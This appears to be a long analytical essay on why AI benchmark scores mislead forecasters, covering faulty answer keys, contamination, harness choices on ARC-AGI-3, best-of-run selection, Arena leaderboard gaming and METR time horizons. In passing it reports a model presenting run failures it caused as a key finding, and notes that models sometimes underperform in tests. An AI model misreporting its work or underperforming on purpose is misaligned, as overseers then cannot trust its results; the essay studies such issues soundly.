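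The organisers' method of choosing questions probably made the problem worse. They kept a question only if leading AI models got it wrong, and a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the key is wrong. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and the models can solve 80% of the questions. The models will fail 190 of the 950 sound questions (0.2 × 950) and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. The organisers keep those 240 questions, and 21% of them have a wrong key, compared with 5% of the submissions.

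A faulty answer key also limits the score a system can get. A system that answers every question correctly would get 82% if 18% of the official answers are wrong, and 71% if 29% are wrong. A score of 71% would fall below the top range of "75% or more" in Good Judgment Open's question. Both error rates come from a few sciences, so the maximum for the whole exam could well be higher.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key usually make AI look worse than it is. They affect all models alike, so they don't change rankings much until scores get close to the ceiling. After that, a model can raise its score only by matching the key's wrong answers.

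Software that grades long or complicated work can err in the other direction. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects such as ring designs, floor plans and animated advertisements. People compare each result with the work of a paid professional, and a project counts as automated if the AI's version is at least as good. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace the human judges with an AI judge. The researchers adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on four older models, then tried it on two newer ones:

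| Model | Automated, by human judges | Automated, by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect, but it got their absolute scores wrong. For one project, GPT-5.5 had delivered a good-looking picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its own crude 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current AI agents are bad at operating the software needed to do so.

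The AI judge would therefore be adequate for a question about which model comes first. But most milestones are thresholds, such as whether any model has automated 15% of the projects. The AI judge would have wrongly resolved that question as yes for both models, when the human verdicts put them far below 15%.

### Answers in the training data

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers were in a model's training data. The model may then be reproducing a memorized answer when it seems to be working one out. Scores dropped significantly when researchers tested models on new problems written to resemble those in GSM8K, and Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely reason.

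Test answers can end up in a model's training data even if its developers don't cheat, because popular test questions get copied all over the internet. Models can also gradually become tuned to a test without being trained on its answers. Developers try many training methods and keep the ones that raise the score, so after a few years the surviving methods suit that particular test.

Rewording the questions is a common check. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically. A drop after rewording doesn't prove that the model had memorised the original questions, since unfamiliar phrasing alone might lower its score. Either way, the original score overstated how well the model could solve that kind of problem.

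A better check uses recent material. Epoch AI tests models on *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game that is almost ten years old, so there is a lot of advice about it online. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest. Researchers then had models play the sequel, released in 2026, and Astra won 35% of its runs at the hardest difficulty.

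That doesn't mean Astra plays the sequel better, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier. The best human players win about 95% of such runs in the sequel, compared with 85% in the original. But Astra didn't do badly at the sequel, which suggests that it didn't depend on remembered advice about the original.

Benchmark makers can also keep the questions private, but this only works if developers can't see them either. That is why people objected when they learned that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath.

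The best evidence that contamination doesn't explain AI's progress in mathematics is that AI has solved open problems, whose solutions weren't in any training set. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and by October, as Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of others. Contamination can still inflate a particular model's score on a particular test, so it remains a good reason to doubt a score that only narrowly passes a threshold.

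### Tasks that stand for something larger

Even if the answer key is right and the model has never seen the questions, the score only covers those questions, while the benchmark's name usually implies a broader ability. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that many developers use as a test. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problems have numbers that are easy to work with. A high score therefore wouldn't predict how well a model handles large numbers, which tend to be harder for language models.

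The choice of tasks is more contentious when the ability is as broad as "economically valuable work". OpenAI's benchmark GDPval covers a wide range of jobs in the American economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are unevenly spread and many tasks aren't worth the price of a leading model. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate.

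GDPx seems the better choice for learning what the most expensive models are good for, while GDPval is more useful to someone worried about ordinary office jobs. A forecasting question about when AI will match professionals at "valuable work" could correctly resolve years earlier on one benchmark than on the other.

People also often read time horizons too broadly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives people and AI the same tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the AI succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) points out that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through web pages, are 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures. At that ratio, a five-hour horizon would shrink to between 3 and 7.5 minutes.

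However, the software and computer-use horizons have both been doubling roughly twice a year. If that continued, forecasters could still use the software figure to predict the computer-use one. A 40-fold gap is 5.3 doublings and a 100-fold gap is 6.6, so computer use would reach today's software level in about 2.7 to 3.3 years.

Even this adjustment fails for freelance work in general. The Center for AI Safety found that AI agents were no less likely to complete projects that took professionals longer. Agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. Such work has no single time horizon, so a question about when AI will do "week-long tasks" has to name the kind of task.

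### From tests to real work

GDPval was an expensive attempt to make a benchmark realistic, with hundreds of experts helping to write its tasks. Within months, GPT-5.2 matched industry professionals on it, yet the effects of AI on the economy remained small. Epoch AI attributes this gap to a limitation that most benchmarks share. Researchers want to run benchmarks quickly and often, so they choose tidy tasks with a clear end, whereas real work is full of vague instructions and missing context.

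The state of the economy is weak evidence for this, because companies can take years to reorganise around a technology that already works. It is more informative to give AI somebody's actual job. In February 2026 an Epoch AI researcher tried it with three of his own tasks:

- Claude Code built a working web page for an economic model, but many of the predictions on it differed widely from those of the real model.
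- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article, and after about forty comments from the researcher it still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again.
- ChatGPT Atlas copied an article onto a publishing site and made up the footnotes.

By October, Epoch AI had turned this into a proper test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on 11 tasks from the organisation's work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would have, and one attempt without help. Staff graded the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work.

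The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. But Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

A score of 65% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the job, because the requirements it met may have been the easy ones. Meeting every requirement is also much harder than meeting most of them. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, its work will be fully acceptable only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

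In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) again tested six models, including newer ones, on Epoch AI's tasks. None met the standard for employees, not even the two models in the title, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks.

This is good evidence that leading AI models can't yet replace Epoch AI's staff without help, but it doesn't establish much more. Eleven tasks from one research organisation are a tiny sample of office work, and the people who graded them were judging their possible replacements. The models also had to get everything right on the first attempt, while the February article mentions that its human author usually gets plenty of comments on a draft.

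The score is also biased downward. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably, and Epoch AI has since partly automated that step. If researchers keep removing the tasks that AI learns to do, the average will stay low no matter how much of the job AI takes over.

The Remote Labor Index draws on a wider range of work. Its best result, by Claude Fable 5, is 15.8%, or 38 of 240 projects. A sample of that size has a margin of error of four to five percentage points either way, so the answer to a question with a threshold of 15% or 20% could depend on which projects were sampled. Fable 5 is older than the models in Epoch AI's tests, so the current figure may be higher.

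### The case for trusting benchmarks

These problems would matter little if benchmarks were wrong in different ways, because their errors would tend to cancel out. Kearns makes this argument for combining many tests. A model's score on one set of mathematics problems is of little interest in itself, but dozens of separate tests meant to measure mathematical ability should together measure it better than any one of them.

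The argument holds as long as the tests' errors are independent. Suppose each test is typically off by 10 points. If the errors are independent, the average of 25 tests is typically off by only 2 points (10 ÷ √25). If instead 30% of the variance in the errors comes from something the tests share, such as a bias toward tidy tasks, the average is typically off by about 5.7 points, and adding more tests of the same sort cannot reduce the error below about 5.5.

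Kearns also tries to separate what a model can do from how it scores. Social scientists already had a method for this from human intelligence testing, which looks for a few hidden abilities that explain why scores rise and fall together. When they applied it to language models, the main "ability" they found was mostly a stand-in for model size, since bigger models do better at nearly everything. Computer scientists, by contrast, predicted performance from size but treated each score as exact, so the quirks of particular tests affected their estimates.

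The thesis combines the two methods:

size → capabilities → scores, with some measurement error

Kearns fitted a statistical model to results from a public leaderboard of language models. It assumes that larger language models tend to have greater capabilities and that scores reflect those capabilities imperfectly. It explained the scores more simply than the social scientists' method, and it predicted scores on tests held back from the analysis more accurately than the computer scientists' method. This supports the idea that benchmark scores reflect real abilities. But the predictions were only about other benchmarks, so they can't reveal a fault that all benchmarks share.

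The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best-known attempt to combine current benchmarks into one scale. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee gives Astra an overall score of 166, against 164 for Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The overall score therefore doesn't show a difference that matters to anyone choosing a model for programming. That difference seems real, because Kan and colleagues found the same pattern in the later GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first on GDPx but did badly at software engineering.

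The index did predict which models would do best at real work, since Astra and Fable 5.1 led both Lee's comparison and Epoch AI's test on its own tasks. But it could not show that the best models would still fall short of an employee. Like the AI judge for freelance work, it ranked the models correctly, but a correct ranking is not enough to tell whether a milestone has been reached. The index's scale also changes, since by late October Astra's score had gone from 166 to 169 without a new version of the model.

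Defenders of benchmarks can also point out that AI progress has often made critics' evidence outdated. When the Remote Labor Index came out, the best agent could automate 2.5% of its projects, and critics of AI hype could cite that figure against impressive test scores. The figure rose more than sixfold in less than a year, although the newer agents also had better supporting software.

In mathematics, the critics were wrong about the inference from score to capability, and the rise in FrontierMath scores turned out to be a better guide than their doubts. Todd had expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new insights. This was a reasonable worry about construct validity. He put the chance of AI solving a major open problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. In July 2025 the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had predicted rapid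 progress of this kind, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

Doubts about a benchmark justify wider uncertainty in both directions, not an assumption that the ability is absent. Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case for inferring ability from a score, because a proof is right or wrong in research just as it is in a test. A chart, by contrast, can satisfy most of a checklist and still be too cluttered to use.

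### What benchmarks do to forecasting records

Because benchmark questions resolve more cleanly than most, a forecaster's scored record on AI is likely to contain a lot of benchmarks and not much about whether AI can do a particular job. Todd's review of recent forecasts has both kinds:

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
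| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
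| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Todd's two worst misses were both on benchmarks, even though he was more optimistic than most. He expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% only in 2030, which was more than three years too late. Epoch AI's corrections to the benchmark may have raised the score, but the best result of 2025 was already above his forecast for the end of 2026.

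Taken alone, the benchmark rows suggest that forecasters badly underestimate AI, but the last row suggests that they understand it quite well. Bad tests don't fully explain the benchmark results, since forecasters also underestimated revenue, which no one can raise by memorising answers. They underestimated AI's progress in mathematics by even more when the question was about open problems. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem of that importance was about 2054.

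Experts disagree about whether forecasters make a systematic mistake about AI. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI "a forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well elsewhere seem to break down there. Top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar prize, before the end of the year. One of the seven, Navier–Stokes, was solved in September. But Alexander also reports that some experts don't think there is a problem with the forecasts.

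A single surprise can't settle this, since something with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. A long list of surprises is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same burst of progress raises scores on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks together, and a forecaster who misjudged it would get all three wrong. Todd's explanation of his own misses fits this. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and his forecasts improved once he corrected for it.

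Still, if the errors were independent bad luck, some would have gone the other way. When forecasters misjudge a trend in the same direction year after year, it starts to look like a bias. On the evidence so far, forecasts of technical progress probably have been biased. Applying the same correction to all other forecasts would be a mistake, as those for GDP and employment show.

A good record on technical questions may not carry over to political and cultural ones either. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) looks back at *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The scenario's technical predictions held up, including that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then turn into agents, but most of its political and cultural predictions did not. Nardo thinks forecasters earned their reputations largely by taking steady trends on graphs seriously,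 which helps much less with predicting an election or a trade war.

AI forecasters show a similar weakness. They now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. A forecaster's score is also a test result, and relying on it for a different kind of question assumes that the skill transfers.

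## Why the same system gets different scores, and why measures expire

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs ARC-AGI-3, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%. It had run both tests itself, on the same set of games but in different harnesses. A forecasting question with a threshold of 85% would have resolved no on the first score and yes on the second.

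A score belongs to a model tested under particular conditions, and a question about the score has to fix them:

- the version of the model, because developers sometimes test versions that they never release
- the harness
- the tools, such as web search or the ability to run code
- the computing budget, including how long the model may think before answering
- the number of attempts, and whether the first, the best or the average counts
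- the set of tasks, since many benchmarks have a public part and a private part
- the tester, since outsiders may get a different result from the developer's, as they did for OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, a question about an earlier ARC benchmark, set a limit on computing costs. OpenAI's o3 passed 85% in time for the option dated 1 January 2025, but the option resolved no because, as a trader pointed out, the run had cost far more than the rules allowed. A cheaper run had reached about 83%. Another trader admitted to betting before reading the detailed rules.

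A system's score can depend on which set of tasks is used, sometimes in unexpected ways. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the benchmark, presumably on the private games, and 13.3% on the public ones. ARC Prize expects lower scores on the public games because it considers them harder.

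### What changed between 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. From one move to the next, a language model keeps only what the harness gives back to it. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model can carry forward notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from earlier moves. When the record gets too long, the software condenses it, a process developers call compaction, instead of cutting it off.

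OpenAI had argued for both features in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. Its engineers found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

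ARC Prize tested Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the Standard harness, Astra would have missed a 50% threshold at medium effort and passed it at high effort. With the adapter, effort made almost no difference. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

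ARC Prize uses a plain harness because it wants to measure the model's intelligence, not the ingenuity of the people who built software around it. A result reported by The Decoder supports this choice. With a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game its builders knew about and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Standard harness also gives every company's model the same conditions, which makes it better for questions about which model is ahead. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the plain harness. Anyone who forecast an ARC-AGI-3 score before September would have had that harness in mind, because the official leaderboard used nothing else.

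But the adapter uses general settings, not tricks for winning particular games. According to Noqta, François Chollet, who devised the ARC benchmarks, would prohibit harnesses made to solve the benchmark but allow general settings open to every customer. Retained reasoning and compaction are settings of this kind, and OpenAI uses both in its own products. The human players ARC Prize tested had no notepad, but they could remember why they had made their last move, so taking that memory away from a model makes the comparison with people less fair.

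For a question about whether AI can do something, the 99.9% therefore seems the better answer. The games were still new to Astra, and a customer who wanted to play them would have no reason to turn its memory off. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is right that the difference in scores came from the harness, but the 62.7% also required a harness, since a model can't play without one. The complaint is fairer about OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which gives the 99.9% in its opening summary without mentioning the lower score.

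Neither harness guarantees that a score shows everything a model can do, because models sometimes underperform in tests.

### Rules that changed while people were betting

Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* uses ARC Prize's verified leaderboard as its only source. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed how it calculated the scores, which depend on how many actions a model needs compared with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline for each level changed from the second-best human player to the median player. The maximum score for a level also rose from 100% to 115%, so that a very good score on one level could make up for a poor score on another. The *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) shows that ARC Prize replaced the versions of several games on the same day.

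The question's creator was "pretty annoyed", because people had already traded on the old meaning of the score. The creator would have preferred the original rules, but nobody outside ARC Prize could calculate the old scores for the private games, so the question had to use the new ones. The practical effect was small, since ARC Prize put the increase at about half a percentage point and Astra's scores in September were above 50% in both harnesses.

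The harness caused more trouble in Manifold's question *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* Someone had reported about 80% on the public games by putting a fairly simple harness around Claude Opus 4.6. The question's creator worried that counting such results would turn it into a question of which lab first submitted a harness for verification, and leaned towards accepting only a "relatively plain" language model. One trader answered that nobody could define that objectively, and others wanted to leave the decision to ARC Prize's leaderboard. That would have been simple in the spring, but since September the leaderboard has had two kinds of score, and the adapter is neither a plain interface nor something a third party built.

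A third question, Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?*, requires a model to reach "the human baseline, as evaluated by the creators of the benchmark". Traders couldn't agree on what that was. ARC Prize defined the baseline as 100%, but a typical person scores much less. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Under the old rules, one trader finished a game in 469 actions, well under the baseline total of 577, but scored only 76.6% because a couple of levels had gone badly.

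By that last standard, Astra was above human level even in the Standard harness, if the public and private games are comparable. Its best score, 99.9%, fell just short of the literal standard of 100%. ARC Prize wrote that Astra, with the adapter, had "matched and surpassed human parity" in the number of actions it needed. Traders could quote that sentence to argue for a yes or the 99.9% to argue for a no. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100%, again with the adapter, which leaves only the harness in dispute.

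Some creators try to settle such arguments after the question has opened. In February 2026, the creator of Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* said that a model had to reach the score "without agents", but that a model running in Claude Code, a program for running coding agents, would qualify. The next day the creator explained that models could use general-purpose software but not software built for ARC. At the time, the best model had scored 84.6% and the question had less than two months to run.

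Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* settled more of these details in advance. It specified which leaderboard column counted and covered disqualified entries and a postponed deadline. It also distinguished a model disqualified for breaking the contest's rules from one whose makers refused to license it as required of winners.

A source's written rules may not settle how a question resolves either. ARC Prize's testing policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, but each of the twelve Astra runs in its table cost more than $17,000. ARC Prize presumably made an exception. A forecaster who had read the cap as a condition of the official score could reasonably object.

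### How extra attempts raise a score

Suppose a question asks whether an AI system will reach 50% on a benchmark of 50 tasks. This system has a 48% chance of solving each task, independently of the others, so on average it solves 24. It needs 25. The number it solves in a single run follows a binomial distribution, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 tasks:

√(50 × 0.48 × 0.52) ≈ 3.5

One extra success is well within the normal variation, and the system reaches 50% in about 44% of single runs. If the developer makes five independent runs and reports the best, the threshold is out of reach only if all five fail:

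1 − (1 − 0.44)⁵ ≈ 0.95

The question now resolves yes about 95% of the time, although the system is no better than before. Averaging the five runs has the opposite effect. The average reaches 50% only about 28% of the time, because lucky and unlucky runs partly cancel out.

Taking the best of several runs also helps a weaker system. With a 40% chance of solving each task, it would reach 50% in about one run in ten. The best of five runs would reach 50% about 40% of the time, and the best of twenty about 87% of the time.

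"Five attempts" can also mean five tries at each task, with the task counting as solved if any try succeeds. In the first example, this would raise the chance of solving each task, and so the expected score, from 48% to 96% (1 − 0.52⁵), while the best of five complete runs would average only about 56%. Real systems gain less from retries than this, because a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. Even so, a question that allows "multiple attempts" without saying which kind could refer to either of two very different scores.

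ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. This prevents anyone from picking the best of several identical runs, but it leaves each score subject to chance. Chance may explain why Astra, with the adapter, did slightly better at high effort than at maximum effort. Anyone who quotes 99.9% is also quoting the highest of six results, though the lowest was still 96.7%.

A lucky score can settle a question about whether "any model" will pass a threshold, even when every developer behaves well. If twenty models of similar ability each take the test once, the first to pass will often have been lucky. The question still resolves yes under its rules, though the same model might score below the threshold if tested again.

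### Leaderboards that depend on votes

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena turns millions of these votes into ratings. On its scale, the difference between two ratings predicts how often voters will prefer one model to the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

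A 100-point lead means voters should prefer the higher-rated model 64% of the time. A ten-point lead, which is enough for first place, means they should prefer it only 51.4% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena had let a few large companies test many private versions of their models and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. As in the best-of-five problem, if the 27 versions had been equally good and each private rating had typically been off by ten points, the highest-rated version would have looked about 20 points better than it was.

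In practice the versions differ, so a company also learns which style voters prefer. The study estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's comparisons, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received about 30%. A company can use this data to train its models for the kinds of requests Arena's visitors make. Arena's operators disputed parts of the study and argued that new votes after a release correct an early score that was high by luck. They do, but they can't correct for a developer tuning its model to please Arena's voters.

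The tested version of a model can perform very differently from the released one, as happened with Llama 4. In April 2025, Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had an Arena rating of 1417, which put it in second place. The rating belonged to an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation. The version people could download was a different model, and it ranked around 32nd when Arena added it to the leaderboard. Arena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what Arena expected from developers, and it tightened the policy. If a question had asked whether Llama 4 would reach Arena's top three, a resolver who checked in the week of the release would probably have resolved it as yes.

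People bet a great deal of money on this leaderboard. Polymarket has run monthly markets on which company has the "best AI model", settled by the top score in Arena's text ranking at a stated time. Arena can adjust its scores statistically for style, because voters tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers. A company can lead with this adjustment, called style control, and trail without it, so the rules for Polymarket's 2025 markets had to specify which scores to use. If two companies tied, the one whose name came first alphabetically won.

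These rules are good for avoiding disputes, and a trader who reads them knows exactly what to predict. But alphabetical order has no bearing on who has the best model, and a lead of a few points has very little. The price mostly reflects which company traders expect to release a model that voters like before the end of the month. A journalist who quotes it as the market's view of who leads in AI is relying on the question's headline instead of its rules.

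### When a benchmark stops being useful

Benchmarks also expire through saturation, when scores are so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates systems. ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026 and was saturated, at least with the adapter, within six months. Its predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, lasted a little longer. Faisal reports that the winning score in the yearly ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and that the organisers have now ended that format. In its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

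A threshold question about a saturated benchmark is usually easy to resolve. Questions about the highest score or the leading model are less useful, because the last point or two may depend on a faulty answer key or on luck. A long-term question can therefore lose most of its interest years before it closes.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug reports and requests from open-source software projects. A model edits the code, and a program runs tests to see whether the change works. OpenAI helped create this version of SWE-bench in 2024 by having programmers screen out bad tasks, and it was the standard measure of coding ability for about a year and a half. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on it and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

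OpenAI gave two reasons. First, it examined 138 tasks that its models often failed and found that the tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that wrote good code without having seen the tests might not score much above 84%. The best published scores were already around 81%. Second, it found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, so further gains might come from better memory of the answers instead of better programming.

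The benchmark was still available after OpenAI decided to stop reporting scores on it, so the effect on an open question depended on the question's source. A question that accepted any credible report could continue with one fewer company reporting. One that relied on an independent leaderboard could continue as long as somebody paid for the tests. But a question about the score OpenAI would report for its next model would have no figure to resolve it. A resolver could annul the question, accept someone else's test in a different harness, or resolve it as "no" because OpenAI had reported no score.

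Of these options, treating silence as a no is the worst for a forecaster who was right about the model, but a strict reading of "OpenAI reports a score above 90%" requires it. Annulling the question is better for that forecaster. However, developers tend to abandon a benchmark after fast progress has made it too easy, so annulling those questions removes some of the cases in which forecasters who expected fast progress would have done well.

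### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, the length of task in human working time that a model completes half the time, should be harder to saturate, because it has no maximum. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR finds it by fitting an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's chance of success on a task from the time a human expert needs. If t is the human time, the curve can be written as:

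P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

The chance is exactly 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. As METR (2026) shows in a technical note, the 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Two models with a 50% horizon of 12 hours can therefore have very different 80% horizons, such as 3 hours if β is 1 and about 1 hour and 10 minutes if β is 0.6. A question that only mentions "METR's time horizon" doesn't specify whether it means the 50% or the 80% horizon.

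To calculate error bars, METR repeatedly draws random samples from its results, first of families of similar tasks, then of tasks within them, then of attempts at each task. It refits the curve each time and measures how much the horizon moves. The estimate is fairly precise when a model solves most of the shorter tasks and fails most of the longer ones. It is less precise when a model solves nearly every task, because there are few failures from which to estimate where the curve falls.

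In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. By February, it was describing even the enlarged collection as nearly saturated. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the figure "extremely noisy" in a post quoted by Understanding AI.

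The top of that interval is over twelve times the bottom, or about 3.6 doublings. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so the interval covers about two years of progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, revisits her January forecast of the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Less than two months later, the interval for a single model contained all three numbers. Cotra concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative, partly because the estimate had jumped from about five hours to twelve in two and a half months. That seems right, but the measurement alone could not show how much too conservative the forecast was.

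The estimates also change after publication. METR first estimated Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. In March it removed an extra penalty term that it had mistakenly included in its curve-fitting, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours. A question with a 14-hour threshold could have resolved yes in February and looked wrong after the correction.

Other choices matter more than this correction. METR acknowledges that different conventions for the human times could change the horizons by more than a quarter. Its testers were skilled professionals, but the best engineers would be faster. It also left out failed human attempts, even though a task that someone gives up on after ten hours probably takes longer than that. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting the failures would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as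 the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could become anything from about 5 to 28 hours.

The same analysis found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount does not change how fast they grow. So the evidence would be stronger for a question about how fast the horizon is doubling than for one about the month in which it passes 24 hours. An error that grows with the length of the task would affect the doubling time, for example if METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

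Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extended the early trend would have relied partly on an unusually easy stretch.

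By August 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra's median of 24 hours is above that limit, as is any threshold of more than two eight-hour working days. In November, METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), described the abilities most relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

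Suppose a question asks whether a model's 50% horizon will exceed 24 hours by the end of the year. If METR publishes an estimate of 30 hours with an interval from 9 to 200, the question literally resolves yes, but on weak evidence. If METR reports only that the horizon is "over 16 hours", the resolver cannot tell whether it exceeds 24. METR could also build a new collection with longer tasks, but the better number it produced would not be the one forecasters had been predicting. Requiring the bottom of the interval to pass the threshold would avoid a yes due to chance, but it would also delay the answer. For example, Opus 4.6 would pass a 10-hour threshold on METR's central estimate but fail it on the lower bound.

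## What it takes to verify a developer's claim

METR runs its time-horizon tests itself, so a forecaster who distrusts a developer can still use the figures. Many milestones have no outside measurement. A developer may announce a result from a model that nobody else can use, or report how much of its own work AI now does. Whoever resolves the question then has to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

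### Grades of support

The weakest support for a claim is a bare announcement, such as a score on a slide. It doesn't rule out that the developer graded the answers wrongly, reported the best of many runs or tested a version it will never sell. An announcement does put the company's reputation at risk, which makes the claim somewhat more credible if outsiders will soon be able to try the model. That risk adds much less credibility if the model stays private.

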